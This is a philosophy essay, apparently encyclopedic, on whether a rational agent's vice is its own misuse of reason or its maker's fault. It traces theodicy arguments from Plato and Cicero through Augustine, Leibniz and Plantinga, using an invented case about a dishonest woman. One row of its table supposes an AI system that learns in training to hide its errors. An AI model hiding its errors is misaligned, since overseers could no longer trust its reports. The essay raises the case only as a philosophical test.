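# Whether a Bad Character Can Be an Agent's Own Misuse of Reason Rather Than a Fault in What It Was Given

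## The argument and its terms

According to an old argument in moral philosophy, a rational agent's bad character is the agent's own fault, because it came from how the agent used its reason, and whoever gave the agent reason is not to blame. The argument began as a theodicy, an attempt to show that the evil in the world does not count against its maker's goodness. Plato gave the earliest philosophical statement of it in *Republic*, in the first half of the fourth century BCE. The Stoics later worked out a fuller version, and the Roman writer Cicero set down an attack on it. People now also ask whether parents are to blame for a child's bad character, and whether anyone who designs or secretly shapes an agent is to blame for that agent's.

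The argument has four premises.

1. The maker gave the agent reason, which is not itself a bad thing.
2. The agent's vice arose from the agent's use of reason, and not from anything the maker gave.
3. That use was up to the agent.
4. Whoever gives a good thing is not to blame for its misuse.

So the vice is the agent's fault and not the maker's.

An invented case makes these premises easier to judge. Mara is quick-witted, and her parents raised her decently. In her first job she lies to cover up a mistake. That evening she justifies the lie to herself, reasoning that the mistake was small, that she had already fixed most of it, and that owning up would only have worried people. The next lie is easier because she already has a justification, and by forty she lies without noticing.

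By then Mara has a disposition, a standing tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way in certain circumstances. She has it even in a week when nothing embarrassing happens and she tells no lies. A vice is a disposition that is morally or intellectually bad, such as cruelty, dishonesty or closed-mindedness. Luvisotto (2023), in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, treats virtues and vices as distinctive sensitivities to reasons, so that an honest and a dishonest person differ in what they notice as well as in what they do. When a colleague asks an awkward question, Mara looks for a way to avoid it before thinking about the answer.

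An agent's endowment is everything it has before it uses its own powers: its faculties, temperament, starting inclinations and limits. Mara's quick wits are part of her endowment, and a timid temperament would be too if she had one. Upbringing is harder to classify. What her parents did before she could reason is part of her endowment, but at fifteen she could weigh what they taught her and reject some of it. The boundary is vague, and premise 2 depends on it. A critic who counts all of her upbringing as endowment can much more easily trace her dishonesty to something she received.

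Misuse of reason is the bad exercise of a reasoning power that the agent could have exercised well. Examples include hasty assent and self-serving justification. Mara's thinking that evening seems to qualify, since the skill she used to find the excuse could also have let her recognize it as one. But saying that an agent "could have" reasoned well already assumes premise 3. A faulty calculator gives wrong sums without misusing arithmetic, and someone who doubts that Mara's reasoning was up to her will also doubt that she misused it.

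### Blaming the agent and clearing the maker

The conclusion contains two claims, that the agent is at fault and that the maker is not, and they rest on different premises. The claim that Mara is at fault depends on premises 2 and 3, that her dishonesty came from her use of reason and that this use was up to her. The claim that her maker is not at fault depends on premises 1 and 4, that reason is a good gift and that givers are not responsible for misuse. It also depends on premise 2, because a maker who had put the dishonesty into the gift could not claim that the gift was good.

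Either claim could be true without the other. A man who lends his car to a friend he can see is drunk shares the blame for the crash, but the driver is no less guilty. Mara could likewise be fully at fault for her dishonesty while someone else was at fault for helping it along. But if a brain tumour that nobody could have foreseen turns a gentle man cruel, neither he nor his parents are to blame. A defender of the gods therefore cannot prove that they did nothing wrong by proving that the wicked deserve blame, or vice versa.

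### Three meanings of "attribute"

Someone who attributes Mara's dishonesty to Mara may mean only that its causes lie in her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. The tumour case illustrates the difference, because the tumour is inside the man but its effects are not his fault. Being a cause of Mara's dishonesty does not settle whether her maker is to blame either. Whoever gave Mara her wits is among the causes of every clever lie she tells, so a defence of the maker cannot rest on denying that the maker played a causal part.

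Responsibility also has two moral senses, which the philosopher Gary Watson separated in 1996. A trait is attributable to an agent when it belongs to the agent and reflects on them. The agent is accountable for the trait when others may fairly demand better of them, resent them or sanction them for it. Levy's summary of Watson in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* applies attributability to actions as well, so that a person is responsible in this sense when her action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value.

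Luvisotto retells Watson's example of a friend who betrays her ideals by taking a dull, secure job over a riskier and more rewarding one. We may think she acted in a cowardly way without thinking that she owes us an apology or that we had any right to demand a different choice. Demands differ from such judgments because it can be unfair to make them. On Watson's account, accountability therefore requires control, since nobody can fairly demand that a person do better unless she was able to.

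The difference between accountability and attributability affects how much the argument depends on premise 3, that Mara's use of reason was up to her. If "fault" means accountability, the argument plainly needs this premise. If it means only attributability, the need is less clear, since her dishonesty might reflect badly on her even if she never had much chance of turning out otherwise. Luvisotto defends the distinction but reports that the philosopher Angela Smith recognises only accountability. Accountability can apply to traits as well as single acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists traits, acts, attitudes and events among the things for which a person can be open to praise or blame.

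### Plato on both sides

The *Republic* closes with the tale of Er, a man who watched what happens to souls between one life and the next. The dead are first punished tenfold for their wrongs or rewarded for their good deeds. Then they come before Lachesis, one of the Fates, to choose their next lives. A prophet throws lots to settle the order of choosing and lays out patterns of lives, far more than there are souls. Before anyone chooses, he announces, "The blame is his who chooses: God is blameless."

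In *Plato's Theodicy*, Ilievski reads this line as two distinct but closely related propositions. He points out that Plato had already said earlier in the *Republic* that god does not cause evils, but had not suggested who or what does. Blaming the chooser is new. Ilievski also translates the line with "responsibility" where the older version has "blame". The Greek word, *aitia*, covers both cause and blame, so a reader can move from causal origin to accountability without noticing.

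The soul that draws the first lot immediately chooses the greatest tyranny on offer, too greedy to notice that it includes eating his own children. When he looks more closely, he beats his breast and blames fortune, the gods and anything except himself. Plato adds that this man had lived his previous life in a well-ordered city and had been virtuous by habit, without philosophy. Like Mara, he had a decent start and then reasoned badly when it mattered. The lots doom no one, since the prophet promises that even the last to choose can find an acceptable life. The soul of Odysseus chooses last and gladly takes the life of an ordinary citizen who minds his own business.

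But Plato also says that the souls chose mostly according to the habits of their former lives. If so, the tyrant's haste may itself have come from his former life. Ilievski answers that no one could be better placed to choose well. The souls remember their punishments and rewards, they have just seen how the universe works, and these experiences have weakened or even cancelled the pull of old habits. He concludes that their ignorance is culpable, because they should and could have known better. This fits the tyrant, who heard the prophet's warning and ignored it. It is harder to reconcile with the remark about habits, which Plato applies to most of the souls he describes.

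In *Timaeus*, Plato gives the maker a longer defence. A craftsman god makes the souls, shows them the nature of the universe and explains the laws they will live under. He gives them all the same first birth so as to slight none. Life in a body will necessarily bring sensation, desire, fear and anger, and a soul will live justly or unjustly depending on whether it masters them. The god explains all this, Plato writes, so as to be "blameless in respect of the future wickedness of any one of them". Lesser gods then build the bodies and must govern each creature as well as they can, except to the extent that it causes its own evils.

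This defence rests on equal treatment and fair warning more than on the goodness of reason. It also involves conceding that the soul's endowment includes passions that come with the body and draw it towards injustice, and that a newly embodied soul is at first so overwhelmed by sensation that it cannot reason at all. Premise 2 can still be true, provided that the passions are not yet vices and reason later becomes strong enough to master them.

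Further on in the same work, Timaeus turns to medicine and draws a very different conclusion. He says that too much seed in the marrow drives a man to pursue pleasure frantically, and that bitter humours trapped in the body make people bad-tempered, rash, cowardly or stupid. He thinks others are mistaken to reproach such people as if they were wicked by choice, because nobody is voluntarily wicked. The wicked man becomes so, he says, "by reason of some evil condition of body and unskilled nurture", and badly governed cities and a lack of good teaching make things worse. Timaeus concludes that we should always blame the begetters more than the begotten and the nurses more than the nurslings, though each person must still try to escape evil and pursue good.

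If that is true of every vice, premise 2 is false, and Mara's dishonesty comes from her body and her upbringing. But the passage contains no charge against the gods, only against parents and teachers, so half of the original conclusion still holds. Ilievski finds a defence of the gods elsewhere in the *Timaeus* that does not involve human blame. The materials did not allow the lesser gods to make the skull both thick and sensitive, and they preferred to give us a shorter, more intelligent life than a longer, duller one. A cracked skull may then be nobody's fault. On this view god is good but not all-powerful, which later theologians could not accept if they held that nothing limits him.

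Commentators disagree about whether Plato contradicted himself. As Ilievski recounts the debate, Archer-Hind argued in 1888 that the blame on the chooser and the claim that no one is willingly wicked imply each other. Taylor thought in 1928 that Plato could not have believed the medical passage and had given Timaeus the opinions of fifth-century doctors. Cornford replied in 1937 that the passage concerns only those disorders of the soul that begin in the body, which would leave other vices open to blame. Ilievski sides with Cornford, and the opening of the passage supports this reading, since Timaeus says he will discuss diseases of the soul due to the condition of the body. But he ends by speaking of "all of us who are wicked", which is hard to read as a remark about a few bodily disorders. Perhaps the best evidence that some responsibility remains is the advice to flee evil, together with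 the statement that parents are to be blamed "more" than children, which still leaves children a little of the blame.

### What "up to the agent" could mean

In the passages above, Plato does not ask whether responsibility can exist if earlier causes fix every choice, so it would be a mistake to read a modern theory of free will into them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* warns against treating ancient debates too quickly as debates about this modern question. The question matters a great deal for premise 3, though, and there are three main positions on it.

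Compatibilism is the view that responsibility can exist even if earlier causes fix every choice. Incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Libertarianism is the view that responsibility requires choices that earlier causes do not fix, and that such choices exist. It is unrelated to political libertarianism.

A compatibilist can accept premise 3 even if Mara's first justification was bound to occur, as long as her own reasoning produced it in the right way. The Stoics thought something like this, and Aristotle traced people's control over their characters to their earlier voluntary actions. A libertarian accepts premise 3 only if Mara could have reasoned otherwise with everything before that moment exactly the same. Galen Strawson argues that neither answer is enough, because no one can be ultimately responsible, which would require being responsible for everything that one's responsibility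 rests on.

Small changes to Mara's story put different premises under strain.

| Version of the story | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Someone foresees what Mara will do with her quick wits and still trains them | Premise 4: givers are not to blame for misuse |
| Mara tells her first lie, before she has any bad habit to explain it | Premise 2: the vice came from her use of reason |
| Behind the separate lies lies a rule that Mara has adopted, putting her own comfort before the truth | Premise 3: adopting the rule was up to her |
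| At forty Mara can no longer help lying, though at twenty-two she could | Premise 3: the use that formed the habit was up to her |
| Mara's reasoning at twenty-two followed from a nature and an upbringing she never chose | Premise 3: her reasoning was up to her at all |
| A hidden designer arranges Mara's life so that she will reason her way into dishonesty | Premises 2 and 3: the vice came from her own use of reason, and that use was up to her |
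| Mara wakes one day with the whole vice and no history behind it | Whether blaming her requires premises 2 and 3 |
| An artificial system does Mara's job and learns in training to hide its errors | Premise 2: where endowment ends and the agent's own conduct begins |

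## Whether a giver is to blame when a good gift is misused

Blaming Mara's parents for her lies seems unfair. Premise 4 generalizes this reaction into the rule that whoever gives a good thing is not to blame for its misuse. The rule cannot be right as it stands, because a man who lends his car to a drunk friend also gives a good thing, and he is partly to blame if the friend crashes. A defender of the maker has to explain why giving someone the ability to reason is different from lending that car. Premise 1 is also too weak to bring reason under the rule, because it states only that reason is not bad, and a thing can be neither good nor bad.

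Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods* (45 BCE) has two speakers argue over the gift of reason. Balbus, who speaks for the Stoics, says that human reason owes its perfection to divine providence. He says that reason lets people farm, sail and predict eclipses, and that by studying the heavens they come to know the gods, which leads them to piety, justice and the other virtues. He adds that the gods care for individuals as well as for humanity at large, and that great Romans such as Curius and Fabricius could not have become what they were without a god's help.

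Cotta, who answers him, is a priest and an Academic, a follower of the sceptical school that grew out of Plato's Academy. According to *Cicero's Project in On the Nature of the Gods and On Divination*, the Academics in this debate withhold judgment. Cotta therefore only has to show that the Stoics cannot defend providence on their own assumptions, not that the gods are cruel or absent.

Cotta reports two Stoic replies to the complaint that people use reason to do harm. One is that children who squander an inheritance still owe their parents gratitude for it. The other is that the fault lies with man and not with the gods. Both replies rest on the thought that the gods give us only the faculty of reason, and that "the use or abuse of it depends entirely upon ourselves", in C. D. Yonge's translation in *Cicero's Tusculan Disputations* (1877), which also contains this dialogue. Cotta says these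 words in his own voice and uses them against the Stoics, though they are easy to mistake for a Stoic slogan.

### Cotta's objections

Cotta begins with crimes that took planning. Medea, fleeing from her father, killed her brother and scattered his limbs so that grief would slow their father's pursuit. Atreus planned the meal at which his brother ate the flesh of his own sons. Cotta then turns to young men in comedies who cheat their fathers, and to the forgers, poisoners and embezzlers in the Roman courts. None of these people could have done what they did without thinking. He concludes that reason makes few people act well, and those only seldom, while it makes many people act badly and often. We keep wine from the sick because it rarely helps and often harms, and he suspects that the gods would likewise have been kinder to keep reason from us.

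The wine comparison depends on how likely harm is. A doctor who does not know which patients wine will hurt can still refuse it to all of them if harm is much more common than benefit. It is less clear that reason does harm much more often than good. Cotta took his evidence from tragedies and criminal trials, where crimes are to be expected, and left out the farming and sailing that Balbus had praised. Even the courts provide evidence for both sides, since drafting the law against fraud that Cotta mentions took reasoning. Wine also does its harm by itself, whereas on the Stoic view reason does harm only when people misuse it. A closer parallel would be a patient who is told to take one glass and drinks the bottle. We would blame that patient, but if most of the doctor's patients had done the same, we would begin to blame the doctor too.

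Cotta has better evidence of a high failure rate, and the Stoics supply it. All philosophers agree, he says, that folly is the greatest of evils, and nobody has ever attained wisdom. If so, everyone who received reason has failed at the thing that matters most. He then claims that it makes no difference whether nobody is wise or nobody can be wise. This is too quick, because a Stoic who says that the misuse is up to us needs that difference. Still, if every user fails, it is harder to believe that the fault lies with the users rather than with what they received, so the evidence also counts against premise 2.

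Another objection is that people can use reason for crime as readily as for virtue. Cotta says that every opinion is a piece of reasoning, which is right if it agrees with the truth and wrong if it does not. He thinks the comparison with an inheritance fails because the gods supply only the capacity to reason. His point seems to be that money is already a benefit when the son receives it, while a bare capacity to reason well or badly has not yet benefited anyone. If so, reason satisfies premise 1 but is not the good gift that premise 4 requires. A Stoic could answer that money is no better in this respect, because a son can ruin himself with it, and the Stoics did not count wealth as a true good.

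Cotta later goes too far when he argues that gods who gave us reason also gave us cunning, and that we therefore owe deceit and every other crime to them. He has just said that the use of reason depends on us. Further on in *De Natura Deorum*, he asks whether anyone ever thanked the gods that he was a good man. People thank them for wealth, honours and safety, he says, but take the credit for virtue themselves. If virtue is our own doing, deceit should be too.

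But the Stoics cannot simply accept this answer, because Balbus had given the gods part of the credit for Curius and Fabricius. A god who helped Fabricius become good could presumably have helped many forgers and poisoners do the same. Balbus cannot credit the gods when people use reason well and then say that the gods are not responsible for how people use it.

Cotta also thinks that results are poor evidence of intentions. Deianira gave Hercules a shirt soaked in a centaur's blood without meaning to hurt him, and it killed him. A man who struck Jason of Pherae with a sword happened to open an abscess that the doctors had failed to cure. The modern translation in *The Gift Does Not Reveal The Intentions Of The Giver* (2023) is clearer than Yonge's that someone's good use of a gift does not prove that the giver meant well. This weakens the argument that the benefits of reason show the gods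 to be kind, and equally any argument that its harms show them to be malicious, although Cotta still asks what worse gift they could have chosen if they had wanted to injure us.

Cotta answers the claim that the fault is man's by comparing the gods to a doctor who blames his failure on the violence of the disease, or a pilot who blames the storm. We would laugh at both, he says, because nobody would have called on them if there had been no danger. This is unfair to doctors, since one who has done everything possible for a dying patient may truthfully blame the disease. The excuse fails only if the helper had taken on the job and had the means to succeed. But Stoic providence meets both conditions. Balbus says that it looks after individuals, and Cicero has Cotta recall the Stoic doctrine that nothing is beyond a god's power, because matter can take any shape. Plato's lesser gods had a better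 excuse, since they had to choose between a thick skull and a sensitive one.

Balbus could also excuse the gods by saying that they attend to great matters and neglect small ones, as he does for hailstorms and ruined vineyards. That excuse does not work for vice, because the Stoics themselves hold that folly is worse than any loss of property.

Cotta asks in one sentence why the gods did not give us a kind of reason that could not produce crimes, and he says soon afterwards that gods who cared for the human race ought to have made everyone good. He does not ask whether a mind incapable of going wrong would still be choosing anything. Many later defenders have based their case on that doubt.

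Cotta's last argument concerns foresight. A father who leaves money to his son can be mistaken in hoping that the son will use it well, but a god cannot be mistaken. Phoebus let his son Phaethon drive the chariot of the sun, and Neptune granted his son Theseus three wishes, which led to the death of Theseus's son Hippolytus. Cotta says we would have to blame these gods if they had foreseen the outcome. He then returns to the example of the doctor and the wine, but now the doctor knows that this patient will drink it and die at once. The doctor therefore has no excuse, however rarely or often wine harms other patients. Cotta argues that providence has no excuse either, because it foresaw that man would misuse reason. The Stoics could answer that providence did not foresee it, and Cicero has Cotta reply, "Nothing could please me more than such an acknowledgment."

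### Plutarch on a god who punishes

Cotta mostly treats the gods as giving humans reason and then not intervening. Plutarch, in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* ("On Stoic Self-Contradictions"), written around 100 CE, argues that the Stoic god is always involved. He is criticizing Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE. Chrysippus wrote that everything, down to the smallest thing, must accord with common nature and its reason, and he applied this to our virtues and vices. The Stoics identified common nature with fate, providence and Zeus, so Plutarch concludes that greed, cowardice and injustice accord with the reason of Zeus, as do thefts, adulteries and murders.

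Yet Chrysippus also says that Zeus punishes vice, and that vice is not wholly useless to the universe, since without it there would be no good. Plutarch answers that Zeus is to blame either way, for making vice if it is useless or for punishing it if it is useful.

Plutarch was a Platonist hostile to the Stoics, but he quotes Chrysippus at some length and claims to do so word for word. Chrysippus replies in part that a useful act can still deserve punishment, as when a general turns a deserter's flight to his own advantage and punishes the deserter anyway. This does not answer the other half of the dilemma, because the general did not arrange the desertion. If the reason of Zeus governs everything and nothing can obstruct it, Zeus looks less like a giver whose gift was misused and more like the one who caused the misuse, and Premise 4 does not defend someone who causes misuse. Chrysippus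 tried to keep the vice on the agent's side by comparing a person to a cylinder, which rolls because of its own shape even though someone else pushes it.

### Lactantius on what reason is for

In *On the Anger of God*, the early fourth-century Christian writer Lactantius discussed a dispute in which the Academics asked the Stoics why, if god made everything for our sake, so many things on land and sea are harmful to us. The Stoics answered that these things have uses nobody has yet discovered, which Lactantius thought was a bad answer. He argued that God set good and evil before us because he gave us wisdom, which consists in telling the two apart. Without evils, we would have no use for wisdom. God could remove them, he thought, but does not want to, because through wisdom we come to know God and gain immortality, and this good outweighs all the harm.

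So Lactantius defends the gift by its worth, and does not need to say that God failed to foresee the harm or could not have stopped it. But his argument suits snakes and diseases better than crimes. Even if people need evils to recognise in order to become wise, it does not follow that anyone has to choose those evils. A child can learn from a label that a bottle contains poison, without drinking it and without anyone having poisoned a neighbour. Any judgement of the gift's worth must also take into account the people who receive reason but never become wise, and according to Cotta that includes everyone.

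### Bayle and Leibniz on foreseen misuse

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher in exile in Rotterdam, put the objection from foresight to Christians in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697). Cotta had already said that a giver who foresees the misuse is to blame. Bayle's version is stronger because the Christian God has more ways to prevent the misuse. This God creates the recipients from nothing, knows every sin they will commit, and could steer them away from sin by grace without damaging their freedom, as many of Bayle's opponents believed.

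Bayle imagines a mother who lets her daughters go to a ball although she knows for certain that they will give in to a seducer there. Before they leave, she urges them to be virtuous and threatens to disown them if they are not. Nobody would think that she loved her daughters or cared much about their virtue. In a later work, the *Reply to the Questions of a Provincial*, he compares a man who has his enemy stabbed with a man who gives his enemy a silk cord, knowing that the enemy will freely use it to hang himself. Bayle thinks the second man wants his enemy dead no less than the first does, and is if anything more malicious, because he also tries to leave his victim with all the blame.

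The silk cord example shows that premise 4 does not follow from premises 2 and 3, because the victim's death results from his own free decision and the giver is still to blame. But the example does not show that a maker is to blame, because a man who gives his enemy a cord for this purpose wants him dead. The mother is a better parallel because she does not want her daughters to come to harm, and a ball is a real pleasure. Rather than conclude that God is guilty, Bayle said that reason cannot answer the difficulty and that Christians must rely on faith. Readers have argued ever since about whether he was sincere.

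Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote his *Theodicy* (1710) largely in reply to Bayle. He traced the possibility of sin to limits that every created thing must have, but he defended the giver by distinguishing God's antecedent will from his consequent will. The antecedent will is God's inclination towards each good considered by itself, including everyone's freedom from sin. The consequent will is his decision after weighing all goods and evils together, and it aims at the best world as a whole. In Leibniz's view, God never wants sin, either for itself or as a means. He permits it because the best possible world includes it, and he could not exclude it without choosing a worse one.

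Leibniz gives the example of an officer guarding an important post in time of danger. Two soldiers in the town are about to kill each other. If the officer leaves to stop them, he fails in his duty, so he stays and permits the fight. He does not want it and is not to blame for it.

This example works because leaving the post would have been worse, which makes the officer innocent. The distinction between permitting and willing does not explain his innocence, since Bayle's mother also permits something she does not want, and we blame her. She too would be innocent if keeping her daughters at home would somehow have led to a greater wrong. Leibniz half admits this when he says that permitting another's sin is acceptable only when preventing it would mean failing in what one owes.

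Leibniz's defence then depends on whether a better world was available. He argues that a perfectly wise and good God must have chosen the best world, so this one must be the best. He does not try to show how each crime contributes to the whole. Someone who already believes in such a God may find this argument satisfying, but it gives Cotta no reason to believe in one. It would also be a poor defence for a human giver, because a mother who claimed an overriding duty would have to say what the duty was.

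### Whether free agents could always choose well

Cotta had asked for a reason incapable of crime, and the usual answer is that a being who cannot do wrong is not free. In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), J. L. Mackie improved on Cotta's question by asking for agents who can do wrong but never do. There is no contradiction in a person freely choosing well on one occasion, or on every occasion. So there is a possible world in which all free agents always choose well. Mackie argues that an omnipotent God could have made that world, and so was not limited to choosing between harmless automata and free agents who sometimes go wrong.

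The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied in *The Nature of Necessity* and *God, Freedom, and Evil*, both from 1974. He accepts that such a world is possible but denies that God could have brought it about, even though God is omnipotent. His example is a mayor who takes a bribe, but the key step is just as clear with Mara.

Suppose that God can arrange everything about the evening of Mara's first lie (her quick wits, the mistake at work, her tiredness, her fear of her manager) except her decision. Call this arrangement C. There is a possible world in which Mara is in C and freely faces the truth, and another in which she is in C and freely excuses herself. Suppose also that if God set up C and left her free, she would excuse herself. Then God cannot bring about the world in which she freely faces the truth in C, because she will excuse herself if he leaves her free, and if he causes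 her to face the truth, then on Plantinga's view she does not do it freely. Had the opposite been true of Mara, God could not have brought about the world in which she freely excuses herself. Either way, there is a possible world that God cannot make real, because part of it is up to Mara. Plantinga calls the belief that God could have made any possible world real "Leibniz's Lapse".

God could try a different arrangement, such as a kinder manager. Plantinga answers that Mara might go wrong at least once in every arrangement that left her free, a condition he calls transworld depravity. Perhaps every free person God could have created suffers from it. In that case, God could not have created a world with free moral goodness and no moral evil. Plantinga claims only that this is possible, which is enough to answer Mackie's charge that believers contradict themselves.

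Plantinga's reply depends on a libertarian view of freedom. For a compatibilist, Mara could be free even if God fixed her decision through earlier causes, so God could have made Mackie's better world. The Stoics held a view close to compatibilism and could not have used Plantinga's reply. A maker who controls the causes and could have chosen ones that produced honest reasoners has to explain why he did not.

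Libertarians also have doubts. Mackie objected in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that an omnipotent God should not be bound, before any people exist, by facts about what they would do. The philosopher Robert Adams had already denied in 1977 that there are such facts, at least about how someone would freely act in circumstances that never arise. If Adams is right, God could not know beforehand what Mara would do in C, so creating her was a risk. That makes God more like Cotta's first doctor, who knows only the odds, than the second, who knows that the patient will die.

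Plantinga's argument is also a limited defence of the maker. It shows at most that a good and omnipotent God could have faced a choice between some moral evil and no free moral goodness, not that any actual giver faced that choice. It also does not answer Cotta's main complaint, that far more people misuse reason than use it well.

### When a giver shares the blame

Premise 4 is false as a general rule, but a narrower version holds. Whether the giver is to blame depends first on whether they foresaw the misuse or should have. But foresight alone is not enough for blame. Parents who teach a child to talk can be sure that the child will one day lie, yet nobody thinks they should therefore not teach the child to talk.

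If the giver is unsure whether a gift will be misused, the likelihood of misuse matters, as do how serious it would be and how much good the gift would do. There is no fixed level of risk at which giving becomes wrong. It is reasonable to give someone the power of speech despite a one in ten chance that they will tell a fib, but no one should lend a car if there is a one in ten chance that the borrower will cause a fatal crash.

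Blaming the giver also requires that the giver could have done something better. The lender can drive the friend home, and a parent can leave the money in a trust, so the better option need not be withholding the gift. The giver can also act after handing the gift over. Cotta says it would have been better to stop Cinna, who had many leading citizens killed, than to punish him afterwards. Plato's lesser gods and Leibniz's officer had only worse alternatives, so they are not to blame.

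How much a giver must do to prevent misuse depends on his duty of care. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife need not ask about the customer's temper, but a father who gives one to his son should know something about his son's. Even a stranger has a duty not to hand a knife to someone who is shouting that he will use it on his wife. The more certain and serious the harm, the less it matters whether the giver had a special relationship with the recipient. This does not apply to makers who intend the vice, because they are no longer merely givers.

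Suppose that Mara's debating coach at school noticed her using her training to excuse her every fault, and could see that this was likely to make her dishonest. He could have taught her to argue against her own excuses, but she was winning tournaments and he let it go. He shares the blame for her dishonesty, though only in part, since he could not have been certain how she would turn out. Her parents knew only that clever children can be sly, so they do not share the blame. The coach's share does not reduce Mara's, provided that her use of reason was up to her.

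A maker with complete foresight, unlimited power and a concern for every individual is harder to defend than the coach, because such a maker cannot plead ignorance or say that the agents were someone else's responsibility. The only defence left is that every alternative would have been worse, and Lactantius, Leibniz and Plantinga each offer a version of it. A maker who knew less or could do less would have more excuses, but would lack some of the perfections that the old defenders of the gods wanted to protect.

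## Where the first misuse comes from

Mara's hundredth lie came from a habit that her earlier lies had formed. But she had no such habit on the evening when she first excused herself. According to Premise 2, her vice came from her use of reason and not from anything her maker gave her, so anyone who defends the premise has to explain where that first bad reasoning came from.

The question leads to a dilemma. If Mara's endowment was sound, it is hard to see why she misused it. If it was unsound, the fault lay in the endowment and premise 2 is false. *The Arbitrariness of the Primal Sin* (Timpe 2013) reports that the Manichees, a religious movement that blamed evil on a dark power opposed to God, posed a similar dilemma about Adam. They asked how he could have fallen if God made him perfect, and why a perfect God would have made him imperfect.

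Calling an endowment "sound" may mean that it contains no vice or, more strongly, that nobody who had it would ever go wrong. If "sound" means only "free of vice", it is easy to see how Mara could have misused a sound endowment. But that doesn't explain why she did, since the same endowment would have served her just as well for honest thinking.

### The Stoics on corruption from outside

The Stoics held that what nature gives a rational being is sound. Diogenes Laertius, who probably wrote in the third century CE, reports their view in *Vitae philosophorum*, his lives of the Greek philosophers: "the starting-points of nature are never perverse". They thought a rational being goes wrong because of the deceptiveness of external things or sometimes the influence of companions.

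Calcidius, a late ancient commentator on Plato, gives an example that scholars usually take to be Stoic. A newborn leaves the warm, moist womb for cold, dry air, and cries. The midwives soothe it with a warm bath, and it comes to think that whatever is pleasant is good and whatever hurts is bad. Later its nurses wish it riches and fame, which the poets also praise, and this makes the mistake worse. The child goes wrong by drawing an understandable conclusion from misleading experience, though nothing in it was corrupt to begin with.

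The physician Galen attacked this account in the second century CE, drawing on Posidonius, a Stoic who had disagreed with his own school about it. If companions corrupt us, Galen asks, who corrupted the first people? He also asks why bad company should affect anyone, since a child naturally attracted only to virtue ought to find vice repellent and not be deceived by pleasure. He adds that even children raised by a philosopher, away from every bad example, would not necessarily turn out well, and he reports that Chrysippus granted this. Posidonius concluded that the seed of vice is in us, and that we need people who will rid us of it more than we need to avoid the wicked.

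The objection about the first corrupters is the weaker of the two, because the Stoics never said that all corruption comes from other people. The warm bath could have misled the first child as well as any later one. The bath also partly answers the second objection, since an infant needs no innate love of pleasure to make a hasty inference about pleasure. But the Stoics also believed that children acquire reason gradually, over seven or fourteen years depending on the report. The infant in the bath therefore cannot misuse reason, because it does not have it yet, and by the time it could correct the mistake, it has believed it for years. What happens to a child before it can reason is part of what it was given. So the Stoics can avoid blaming nature only by putting much of the blame on a child's first surroundings, which they believed providence had also arranged.

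### Augustine's search for a cause

Augustine comes close to stating premise 4 in his early dialogue *On Free Choice of the Will*. In a passage Timpe quotes, he writes that "we should not blame anything when someone uses it wrongly", and that the blame belongs to the user. He thinks all wrongdoing consists in neglecting eternal things and pursuing temporal ones as if they were great. When his friend Evodius asks where this turning away comes from, Augustine answers that he does not know, because it is a falling short and there is nothing there to know. He still insists that it is ours, since a soul turns away voluntarily and not by nature, as a stone falls.

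Augustine gives a fuller argument decades later in *City of God*, where he looks for an efficient cause of the first evil will, meaning something that made it evil, and rules out each candidate. A good will cannot have done it, since it would be absurd for a good will to cause sin. Another evil will cannot have done it either, because then that one would have been the first. The will also cannot have been evil from eternity, because an evil will has to exist in some nature and harm it, and it can only harm a nature that had some good to lose. The last candidate is something without a will. It would have to be inferior to the angels, since anything equal or superior to them would have a good will of its own. But even the lowest earthly thing is good in its own way, so it cannot have made the will evil. Augustine concludes that the will became evil by itself, by wrongly desiring something lower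 than God.

Augustine assumes that good things cannot cause evil ones, which is doubtful. Rain is good, and it causes floods. He needs the narrower claim that nothing good can make a will evil, and he mostly relies on the reader to find it absurd that something good could.

Augustine supports his conclusion with the example of two men, alike in body and character, who see the same beautiful person. One begins to want something he should not, and the other restrains himself. The beauty cannot explain the difference, because both saw it. Neither can their flesh or temperament, because these are the same in both men. A secret temptation by an evil spirit would not explain it either, because Augustine supposes that the spirit tempted both equally, and the man who gave in still consented by his own will. The only difference between them is that one was willing to fall away from chastity and the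 other was not.

If two people were alike in every respect and still acted differently, nothing they shared could explain the difference. But Augustine does not show that two such people would ever act differently. A Stoic could answer that the same character and the same impressions always lead to the same assent, so if one man gives in and the other does not, they must have differed in some way we missed. Augustine assumes in his example that the difference has no cause, so the example cannot be evidence for that.

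He then asks why the man corrupted his own will. His answer is that the will was made out of nothing, and what comes from nothing can lose its goodness. But God made both men out of nothing, so this may explain why either of them could fall, but not why only one did.

Augustine then tells the reader not to look for an efficient cause of an evil will. He says it has only a "deficient" cause, because it is a failure and not an achievement, and that looking for its cause is like trying to see darkness or hear silence. He is relying on the idea that evil is a privation, the absence of something that ought to be present, rather than a positive thing that someone made. Blindness is a privation in a man but not in a stone, because a stone isn't supposed to see. If Mara's dishonesty is only a missing concern for the truth, then strictly speaking nobody made it.

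Yet calling Mara's vice a privation does not clear her maker, because absences often have ordinary explanations and people are often to blame for them. A houseplant may die for lack of water because its owner went on holiday. Similarly, if Mara lacks a concern for the truth, we can ask why she lacks it and whether someone should have given it to her.

So Augustine also relies on the claim that the failure is voluntary. He argues that a will cannot become evil unwillingly, and therefore deserves punishment when it does. He blames avarice and pride on the person who loves gold or power too much, not on the gold or power. But a critic who blames the person's endowment can accept that gold is blameless and still ask why the person loved it too much.

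A chapter later, Augustine undermines his own example of the two men. He says that no angel could have produced its own good will, because it would then have made itself better than God made it. The angels who fell therefore either received less grace than the others, or began as their equals while the others received more help. In both cases, God gave the two groups different things. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, concludes that Augustine's explanation of the devil's sin makes God responsible for it, though Wood notes that Augustine has defenders. Balbus had the same problem when he credited the gods with Fabricius's virtue. If every good will depends on God's help, it is hard to maintain that bad wills are unrelated to a lack of that help.

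### Anselm's two inclinations

In *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue written between 1080 and 1086, Anselm tried to explain the devil's sin without assuming that some angels had received more help than others. The devil's sin is especially hard to explain because he had an excellent mind and nothing evil yet existed to tempt him.

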